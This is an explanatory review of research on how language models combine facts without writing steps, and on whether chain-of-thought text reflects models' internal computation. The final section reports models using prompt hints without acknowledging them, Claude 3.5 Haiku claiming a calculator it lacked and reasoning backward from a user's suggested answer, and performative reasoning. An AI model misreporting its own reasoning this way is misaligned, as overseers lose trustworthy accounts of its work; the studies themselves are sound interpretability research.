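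These experiments provide less evidence about two-hop questions than the table might suggest. Adding two recalled numbers needs no bridge entity, and the equation task gives every value in the prompt. Only the letter task resembles the Dallas question. One example is finding the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, where the second step is spelling rather than recalling another fact. The transplants used the addition and equation tasks.

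An accuracy gain from filler doesn't by itself prove that a model did more work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler on arithmetic and on counting variables in computer code. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the filler, the task and the prompt. For example, some kinds of filler lowered the multiplication scores of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, when the prompt contained no solved examples, but gave the best scores when the prompt contained ten.

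Baherwani's team also stopped Qwen's filler positions from attending to anything before them, and filler still helped with multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. Those positions couldn't have processed the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing what the final position attended to. Brauer and colleagues' transplants rule out this explanation for part of the effect in their tasks, but nobody has run the same check on the number chains, where filler raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34%.

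### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's then-new GPT-6 Astra with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and told the models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

Four of the questions are progressively longer versions of the same chain. To answer any of them, a model has to identify the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The first question names the capital, Belgrade. The second instead describes Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, the third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also describes Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

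| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can follow at most about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Few international airports are named after an inventor, so Astra might have guessed Belgrade's without identifying the city. If it had relied only on that guess, its accuracy should have been the same from every starting point, but accuracy fell as the chain got longer.

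Subramani's test is informal. He asked each question 20 to 50 times, which shows how reliably a model answers that question but not how well it would answer others. Unlike Yang's team, he didn't check systematically for shortcuts. He made up many of the questions himself, though, so he thinks Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that on September 7, 2026, Astra also answered all 1,000 questions in a larger lookup test, with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The task's name suggests that the prompt supplies the links, as the tables did for Opus 4.5. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow long chains without writing out the steps, but not that it can recall ten facts in succession.

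Part of the difference may come from Astra's design. Both Subramani and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discuss it as a looped transformer, which reuses its layers. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not looping. He finds this explanation inadequate and suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. A model that identifies Belgrade late in one pass through the layers could look up the city's airport in the next pass, much as back-patching allowed in Biran and colleagues' experiments.

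## Why do models that know both facts fail to combine them?

Researchers have trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so that they can control every example and find out what a failing model's training lacked. Such a model can recall a fact perfectly when asked for that fact alone but still be unable to use it as a second hop, because its later layers never learned to look it up.

### Memorising first, combining much later

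Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 8 layers on a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is an arbitrary token, so no name gives anything away. One pair of facts, in the notation of the Dallas example, looks like this:

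e₀ r₀ → e₁

e₁ r₁ → e₂

The model reads the tokens on the left and has to predict the one on the right. The two-hop question is

e₀ r₀ r₁ → ?

and the right answer is e₂. The model can work out the bridge entity e₁ at the position of r₀ at the earliest, and it has to give the answer at the position of r₁.

The researchers showed the model every fact on its own. They also built two-hop training examples from 95% of the facts (the practised facts), but not from the remaining 5% (the isolated facts).

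In one run, training included 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for each practised fact. After about 14,000 steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay researchers call grokking. The model showed no sign of success on questions that combined two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

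The logit lens showed e₁ clearly at the position of r₀ in layer 5 from the start of grokking. Patching that position hardly affected the answer at first, but the effect grew during the delay as the model got better at new questions. Wang's team infer that the model first memorised e₀ r₀ r₁ → e₂ as a unit, a direct route, and later built a chained route whose second hop runs in layers 5 to 8.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found the same mismatch in similar models. Before their model could answer new two-hop questions, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases where the first fact was practised.

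Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each solution stores. Memorising requires storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Chaining requires storing the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of those used as second hops in the upper layers, for a total of at most 80,000 items. Training includes weight decay, which pushes weights towards smaller values and eventually favours the solution that stores less.

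The number of stored items is only a rough measure of complexity, but predictions based on this explanation held up. The switch happened sooner with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished memorising its training set. Adding entities while keeping that ratio constant did not make the switch happen sooner.

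It also explains why models fail to combine two facts they know. No training example requires an isolated fact in the upper layers, so training doesn't push the model to store a copy there.

### Only the second fact needs practice

Two isolated facts make a blunt test, because either hop could be at fault. Ye and colleagues therefore also tested mixed pairs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the test in August 2026 with an 8-layer model, which its researchers trained for 3.5 million steps on the same kind of data:

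| First fact (e₀ r₀ → e₁) | Second fact (e₁ r₁ → e₂) | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | More than 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

Ye's team also took some practised facts and deleted only the training examples that used them as the second hop. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even though training still included them as first hops. The deletion did not affect other questions. The model can therefore use a fact as the second hop only if training included it in that role, with a different first fact leading to its subject.

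This may be why Llama 3 could get from an invented person to the real creator of Scala but couldn't chain two invented facts. Ordinary text could have trained it to use the Scala fact as a second hop, but nothing had trained it to use the invented facts that way.

### What the upper layers learn instead

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. In the trained model, the logit lens shows the bridge entity, e₁, at the position of r₀ by layer 5. From layer 6 onward, e₂ becomes more likely at r₁. The researchers therefore took the layer-5 vector at r₀ as the model's representation of e₁.

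They then tested whether the model represents e₁ the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. They ran the model on a different single fact that also ends in e₁, copied the layer-5 vector, and used it to replace the original vector in the two-hop question. If the model still answers e₂, the two vectors are interchangeable.

Early in training, the swap mostly failed. Vectors from practised facts started to work around when the model began to answer new questions about those facts. Vectors from isolated facts started to work later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first fact. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the vector. The model can therefore answer questions with an isolated first fact because that fact produces much the same e₁ as a practised one, and the upper layers have already learned to continue from there.

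When the model sees the second fact on its own, as e₁ r₁, e₁ is in the prompt, and the lower layers can find e₂ by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn this representation of e₂ into an output token. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of e₁ and have to combine it with r₁ to find e₂, which training on the single fact never required.

Blocking attention confirmed the difference. For single facts, blocking attention from r₁ to e₁ in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy, but blocking it in lower layers reduced accuracy a lot. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from r₁ to r₀ in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in lower layers had almost no effect.

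The best evidence comes from retraining only the model's upper layers. The researchers fed the model's internal vectors for e₁ and r₁ directly into layer 6 and trained the layers above to produce e₂. They did this for every isolated fact, without adding any two-hop examples. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that had failed. Some improvement was likely, because this training closely resembles the second half of a two-hop question. But the result does locate the fault in the upper layers, since the lower layers did not change during this step.

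The problem does not arise when neither lookup depends on the other. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even on facts it had seen only in isolation. It looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly did better at adding two recalled numbers than at using their sum to look up an element.

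### More hops need more examples and more layers

These experiments cover only two hops. Yao and colleagues, whose four-hop model retrieved its entities in order from layer to layer, also measured how much training each extra hop required. They taught GPT-2-style models all the individual facts about a set of invented people, such as who instructs whom, and varied the number of multi-hop training questions. The table gives the smallest number of training questions that raised accuracy on new questions above 80%, and the model depth at which accuracy passed 90% on the smaller dataset.

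| Hops | Questions needed, 250 people and 10 relations | Questions needed, 500 people and 20 relations | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 | 5 |

Yao's team describe the growth in data as exponential and the growth in depth as linear, but both descriptions rest on three data points. The training sets in the two-hop rows are the smallest the researchers tried, so the true minimum may be lower.

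Another result supports the explanation that the amount of data needed grows mainly because there are more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, a four-hop question can contain 20⁴ = 160,000 different sequences of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, which leaves 400 sequences, 20,000 questions were enough to learn the four-hop task, even though each question still required four facts. The models still did far more than memorise, since two million questions are only an eighth of the 16 million possible ones.

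Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the model trained in stages builds the later hops on top of the early ones. Starting from the pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the number of questions needed on the larger dataset, which stayed at 200,000 and 2 million.

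### The same limit in ordinary sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English biographies of 100,000 invented people instead of arbitrary tokens, which lack the variety of natural language. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. A typical question asks when someone's closest friend was born.

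The researchers divided the people into an exposed population and a held-out population, keeping each person's friends and enemies in the same population as that person. They pretrained the model on five differently worded biographies of everyone. For the exposed population only, they added texts that combined two facts, written either as sentences or as bare subject–relation–object triples. Only some versions named the friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining exposed people and the held-out population.

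| Combined texts in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the results in the last column, because the model in the bottom row correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about held-out people. With triples alone, it answered 40%, so the triples row is a weaker test. A Llama-style model of similar size showed the same pattern. Without combined texts, models up to six times larger stayed at 1% on held-out people.

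Naming the friend didn't help on its own, probably because the model then never has to find the friend itself. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes a more direct approach, which added training objectives that rewarded a model for representing the bridge entity internally. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The 76% is weak evidence that the model learned to combine facts, because the combined texts were about the exposed people themselves. The model may have memorised a direct association between a person and the friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that it learned associations specific to those people rather than a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% throughout, which is consistent with their suspicion.

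Their conclusion that people must appear in combined texts is also broader than the test supports. Held-out people have only held-out friends, so every test question about them combines two isolated facts. In the symbolic experiments, models did well when the first fact was isolated and the second was practised, but Karmim's design does not include that combination.

### Running the same layers again

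If the trouble is that upper layers lack facts stored in lower ones, a looped model could avoid it by using the same block of layers for both hops:

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

Here f is the whole block and h(r) the vectors after r passes.

Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 by giving layers 5 to 8 the same parameters as layers 1 to 4. The model then learned to combine isolated facts, though much later than practised ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the same design more widely, including on facts from Wikidata:

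| Looped model | Practised, then isolated | Isolated, then isolated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

All of these would be close to zero in the ordinary symbolic model. The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives only about 60% for two isolated facts in the looped symbolic model, though that is still a large improvement.

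Sharing parameters also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the layer-5 vector for e₁ in a two-hop question with the layer-1 vector for e₁ when the prompt names it. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. The second pass therefore receives e₁ in a form that the block can already process.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) reached the same result in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with a block of four layers. A model that ran the block once never combined isolated facts, and neither did an ordinary 8-layer model that used as much computation as two passes. With two passes, the model learned to combine them after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, compared with about 2,000 for four passes.

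Extra passes at test time also let models follow longer chains than any in their training. Kohli's team trained models on chains of up to 12 hops, and one that used eight passes in training could handle up to 19 hops. But after a certain number of passes, the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer shrinks again, which the researchers call overthinking.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) suggests that the information the loop passes on also affects how well the model learns. Its model, which feeds token embeddings back into the block alongside the usual vectors, learned two-hop questions faster and generalised better than a plain looped model.

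### A false success at 60 hops

Kohli's team first obtained a much stronger result on an earlier dataset, but the models were inferring the answer from the last few relations and ignoring most of the chain. These looped models were trained on chains of up to 40 hops and did well on chains of 80. The researchers then took a 60-hop question and replaced its internal vectors one at a time with those from another 60-hop question. Only changes towards the end of the relation sequence had a strong effect.

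This is possible because different entities can lead to the same one. Suppose there are 200 entities and each relation sends every entity to a random target among them. After one hop, only about 126 entities remain possible. After 40 hops, about ten remain, whichever entity the chain started from. The later relations alone therefore narrow down the answer.

The researchers removed the shortcut by making each relation a permutation, so that no two entities share a target. The end of the sequence alone then can't rule out any of the 200 answers. On this dataset, a model trained on up to 16 hops reached 24 hops. The internal test covered only one example, but the more modest result on the new dataset supports its conclusion.

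Real relations are rarely permutations. Many cities share a state and many states share a country, so a model may use the same shortcut on a long chain of real facts. A high score on such a chain is weak evidence that the model does many successive lookups, unless the test also varies the starting point and the early relations.

### Changing the training data instead

Other researchers have kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts without any two-hop examples. They argue that nothing in this training makes a model represent e₁ similarly when it is an answer and when it is part of a question. When they replaced e₁ in e₁ r₁ with the model's vector for the answer to e₀ r₀, the model couldn't produce e₂.

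Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds examples in which the model simply repeats the bridge entity:

e₁ → e₁

Models answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly when there was one possible first-hop relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine.

This success doesn't come from a chained route. Lin and colleagues got it even from a one-layer model that only adds up scores:

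score(e₂) = w(e₀, e₂) + w(r₀, e₂) + w(r₁, e₂)

where w(x, y) is the score that token x gives to answer y. The model has no second step in which to look anything up, so e₀ itself must favour e₂. The identity examples bring this about indirectly. They make e₁ favour itself as well as e₂, while the first fact makes e₀ favour e₁. Training tends towards simple solutions in which tokens share patterns of scores, so e₀ picks up the preference for e₂ as well. The result is a direct route that the model learned without ever seeing e₀ and e₂ together.

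The shortcut understandably breaks down with more relations. If e₀ leads to nine bridge entities, it favours nine answers, and r₀ can't reliably pick out the right one because it adds the same scores whatever the starting entity. GPT-2's accuracy declined in step with the one-layer model's, which suggests it used a similar shortcut.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, models can't answer two-hop questions without training on identity examples. Identity examples aren't necessary in general, since Wang's models learned to chain practised facts without them after training on two-hop examples.

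In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, described a different change to the data. They kept the two-hop examples for practised facts and also showed every single fact with a meaningless token m in front:

m e₁ r₁ → e₂

This puts r₁ in the third position, as in the two-hop question. An ordinary 8-layer model then learned to combine isolated facts with complete accuracy on a small, dense network of 200 entities and 20 relations.

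In the comparison runs, the model still couldn't combine isolated facts when only those facts had the extra token. It succeeded partially when practised facts had the token but only some isolated facts did. Without two-hop examples, it couldn't even combine practised facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links isolated facts to the practised ones, for which the model has already learned the second hop.

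The paper doesn't trace the model's activity, so it is unclear why moving r₁ to third place helps. The new order doesn't force the upper layers to look up e₂, because the prompt still names e₁ and the lower layers could look up e₂ as they do for any single fact. On the full network of 2,000 entities, the improvement was incomplete when training ended.

Venuto and Venuto also tried the identity bridge, again without two-hop examples, and got 0%. Their network has 20 relations at both hops, many more than Lin's. Of the two changes to the data, their own is more likely to teach a chained route, because it depends on two-hop examples and still works with this many relations. The evidence for looping is stronger, because several teams have made it work and one has shown how the bridge entity's representation changes.

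### From invented facts to large models

Several findings in pretrained models fit the idea that a second hop needs its own copy of a fact. For example, back-patching works, and early-layer edits to GPT-J failed when the edited fact came second. Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper set of layers for most facts, which suggests that large models may hold the extra copies that small models lack for isolated facts.

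Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on SOCRATES questions about countries because training texts often combine such facts. This also fits the exposure account, since those texts would give a model practice in using the facts as second hops, but nobody has counted how often such practice occurs in a real training corpus.

The Wikidata test is a step towards realism, but its researchers had to select unusually dense facts. They estimated that grokking needs at least about 5.4 two-hop examples per single fact, and they sampled 7.2. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common multi-hop dataset. If ordinary text were equally sparse, these results suggest that models would do little latent reasoning outside familiar subjects. But a question dataset is a poor guide to trillions of words of text, where one fact appears in many wordings and often near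 related facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether seeing related facts near each other could replace explicit practice at combining them.

Ordinary pretraining may also provide some of these remedies. Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text acts as a weak identity bridge because it constantly repeats and restates names. Kohli and colleagues caution that their experiments on small models don't include varied wording or distracting information, and they don't claim that the benefits of looping carry over in full beyond this setting.

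Large models are therefore unlikely to fail as completely as small ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered many of the two-hop questions linked by numbers without writing any steps, and its training is very unlikely to have been designed for them. We also can't infer from the millions of questions in Yao's experiments how many real training would require. But even in large models, knowing a fact well enough to answer a direct question probably doesn't make it available as a second hop.

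## Does the reasoning a model writes match what it did inside?

A model that fails to combine two facts internally can often reach the answer by writing the bridge entity first. Researchers often treat these written steps as a record of how the model got there. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. By this count, 21.7% build methods or safety arguments that depend on the written steps reflecting the model's actual computation.

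The degree to which they do is the faithfulness of the reasoning. (Arora and colleagues' ratio of the same name is something else, a score for a set of neurons.)

### What a faithful explanation has to do

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the model's decision. An explanation can fall short of this if its steps misdescribe the computation, if it leaves out something important, or if the answer doesn't depend on its steps.

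Barez and colleagues also list soundness, which means that the steps follow the rules of good reasoning. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their list, because a model could reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. They accept that a faithful explanation doesn't strictly need soundness, yet they also call everything on the list jointly necessary.

Suppose a model answers "Austin" at once and then explains, "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin." The answer can't depend on the explanation, because the model wrote the answer first. If the model works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanation correctly describes the chained route but omits the direct connections from Dallas to Austin. This omission is more serious the more the direct route contributes to the answer, but nobody has measured that contribution.

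The model would probably write the same sentence if it had used only a direct route or had guessed, because this is how people explain the answer. So even when the explanation matches what the model did inside, the match may be a coincidence.

If the model writes that Dallas is in Texas before answering, later forward passes can use "Texas" from the text. They don't have to, because a direct route from "Dallas" in the prompt would still work. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes systems that use written chains to reason, whose thinking the chains can reveal, from systems in which the chains play no role. Getting accurate reports of internal states from the second kind of system is a separate and harder problem.

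Other researchers define faithfulness differently. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. They argue that a network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so any short text has to leave things out. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) examines whether the steps that predict an answer are also the ones whose meaning supports it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how the content of the text and of the internal activity develops over time. The same chain of thought could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a percentage of "unfaithful" answers is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

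### How Haiku adds, and how it explains adding

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method schools teach: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph for "95" looks quite different. Haiku works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. For the rough size, features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 promotes sums that end in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

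The researchers tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91. The second answer counts against the idea that Haiku added 9 to 9 in the first test, because that idea predicts 92 in the second.

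The last-digit feature also appeared in text where nobody asks for a sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku worked out the year for volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

These interventions are good evidence for the two routes. The evidence that Haiku does not also carry the 1 is weaker, because the tool that found no sign of carrying misses part of the computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) provides some support from another model, Llama 3.1 8B. It describes an addition module that operates on circular representations of numbers, which isn't the school method either.

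Lindsey's team suggest that the mismatch comes from training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that nobody wrote down, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

Barez and colleagues class this as a case where the explanation loses information but isn't false. That seems too generous, since Haiku wrote that it "carried the 1" and the graph contains no such step. They also list it among the failures of chain of thought, although Haiku wrote the explanation after its answer. The example shows that a model can misdescribe a computation it has already finished, but not whether models use the steps they write before answering.

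### An honest calculation, an invented one and a backward one

In three further examples, Haiku wrote its steps first. One problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote the right value, and the graph shows that it found it by computing the square root of 64.

The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. For instance, Haiku could have favoured digits that are common in cosines, since cosines are close to 1 or −1 more often than to other values.

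In the last example, the problem was to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt added that the user had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activate a feature that amounts to "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". Haiku therefore worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its written steps go from the cosine to the final answer. The real cosine is about 0.76 if the number is in radians, so 0.8 doesn't look suspicious.

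Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. Changing the suggested answer is a simpler test because it needs no access to the model's activity. When the researchers did this, Haiku's steps on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes wavered in its text but always computed 8 as the square root of 64 and ended with the right answer.

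The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers built the problems themselves and had a clear guess about what they would find. Detecting backward reasoning in ordinary text without such a guess would be much harder.

The three requirements come apart in these examples:

| Example | Steps true of the computation? | Important omission | Can the answer depend on the steps? |
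|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin", explained afterwards | Yes, of the chained route | The direct route | No |
| 36 + 59, explained afterwards | Partly, but no sign of carrying | The estimate of size | No |
| Square root, steps first | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Cosine, no hint | No | That the value was a guess | Yes |
| Cosine, with a hint | No | The suggested answer | Yes |

In the bottom row, Haiku still had to multiply 0.8 by 5, so its final answer may well have depended on the 0.8 in the text. The written reasoning could therefore pass a test that changes the 0.8 and checks whether the answer changes, even though its account of where the 0.8 came from is false.

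### Hints that models use but don't mention

Attribution graphs are too much work to produce for thousands of answers, so most studies test behaviour instead, by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment that later work followed. According to Barez and colleagues, the experiment arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option with that letter, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the arrangement in their explanations and argued for whatever option they had picked. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, treats this as a test of a simple causal picture in which the question determines the steps and the steps alone determine the answer.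 If that picture were right, a detail that never appears in the steps shouldn't affect the answer.

Later researchers used explicit hints and models with more training in reasoning. Barez and colleagues report the first four figures below, and *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier hint tests, reports the other two:

| Researchers | Model and hint | Share of cases where the model acknowledged the hint |
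|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 25% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | About 39% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1, harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1, helpful hints | Under 2% |

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 alone ranges from under 2% to almost 95%. It evidently depends heavily on the type of hint and the counting method, so no single figure measures how faithful a model is.

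Leaving a hint out of the written reasoning is an important omission, but it doesn't prove that the written steps were false or that the model ignored them. *Opening the Black Box* goes further and concludes that chains of thought are often after-the-fact rationalisations that don't drive the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested that interpretation on three small Llama and Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed away from the model's original answer.

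When a model switched to the option a hint suggested, its written reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced the reasoning that left out the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So some of this reasoning still affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also split the hint's effect in two, in the same way as one can split the effect of Dallas into a direct part and a part that passes through Texas. Here the written steps take the place of Texas. If p is the probability of the suggested answer, then

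direct effect = p(hint, old steps) − p(no hint, old steps)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new steps) − p(no hint, old steps)

The model wrote the old steps without the hint and the new steps with the hint in the prompt, though the new steps don't mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for every model and every set of questions. When the hint was metadata that stated the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

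A model can thus write an argument for the suggested option and then follow it, much as Haiku wrote 0.8 and then multiplied it. This suggests that the written steps affect the answer. But that is a weak test of the reasoning, because text that argues for option B, or just names it, tends to make B more likely under any prompt. The reader also still doesn't learn why the model began to argue for B.

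Zaman and Srivastava also suspect that models often leave out the hint only because a short text can't include everything. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains from Gemma, this chance was close to 90% for the professor hint. Sixteen independent chains would reach 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. For the other kinds of hint, the chance barely rose with more samples. They take this contrast as a sign that their measure separates incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, but it could also arise if each chain were much less likely to mention the other hints.

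The 80% figure may be inaccurate, because the researchers used a language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint, and in their own check it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their findings about whether the steps mattered held when they repeated those tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### Finding the answer before the text reveals it

Hint tests compare two versions of a prompt. Several studies from 2026 instead follow the model's internal activity while it writes.

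*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models that reason at length before answering. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers looked for the model's eventual answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict it from the model's internal activity. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They also asked a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated a final choice.

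On MMLU-Redux, a set of general questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text showed a decision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the text reader could identify the answer about as early as the probe could detect it inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged somewhat even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

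On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% to R1's eventual answer before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. But on a question about Python, the probe changed its prediction at about the point where R1 wrote that two versions of the language differ.

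Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative. Part of the gap comes from their instruction to Gemini not to name an option unless the text supported one. But Gemini had the same instruction on the science questions, where R1 showed almost no gap, so the instruction can't explain the difference between easy and hard questions.

The forced answers are more informative than the probe here because they show that the model could already produce its answer without the remaining steps. They don't show that those steps were false or could never have changed the answer. R1 may have been checking an option it already favoured without writing that down.

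Expressions of doubt seem less performative. In responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in other responses. But the researchers found no consistent link between when R1 expressed doubt and when the probe's prediction shifted.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) makes a similar comparison without training a probe. It uses the logit lens after each written step to measure the probability of the right answer, then compares this with what the text has revealed so far. Patchscopes gave the same result on about three quarters of the steps. Because the measure tracks only the right answer, it would miss cases where the model settled early on a wrong one.

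### Why matching words prove less than a changed answer

Suppose a researcher finds "Texas" represented inside a model while it writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin". This match between the text and the internal activity is almost unavoidable, because to write "Texas" the model has to represent it at that position, at least as the next word. It would do so even if it then produced "Austin" by a direct route.

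Finding "Texas" in the model's activity before it starts to write is a little more informative, but ordinary enrichment could also have produced it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states that its probes test whether the activity represents a piece of information, regardless of whether the model uses it.

The same limit applies to comparisons over a whole chain. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* tracks word frequencies in the text alongside the content of the internal activity, on questions about common misconceptions. The two change in more similar ways in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, particularly near the end, so comparing them could help flag unfaithful chains. But the text and the activity both respond to the same question, which alone would make their content similar even if the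 text had no influence on the answer.

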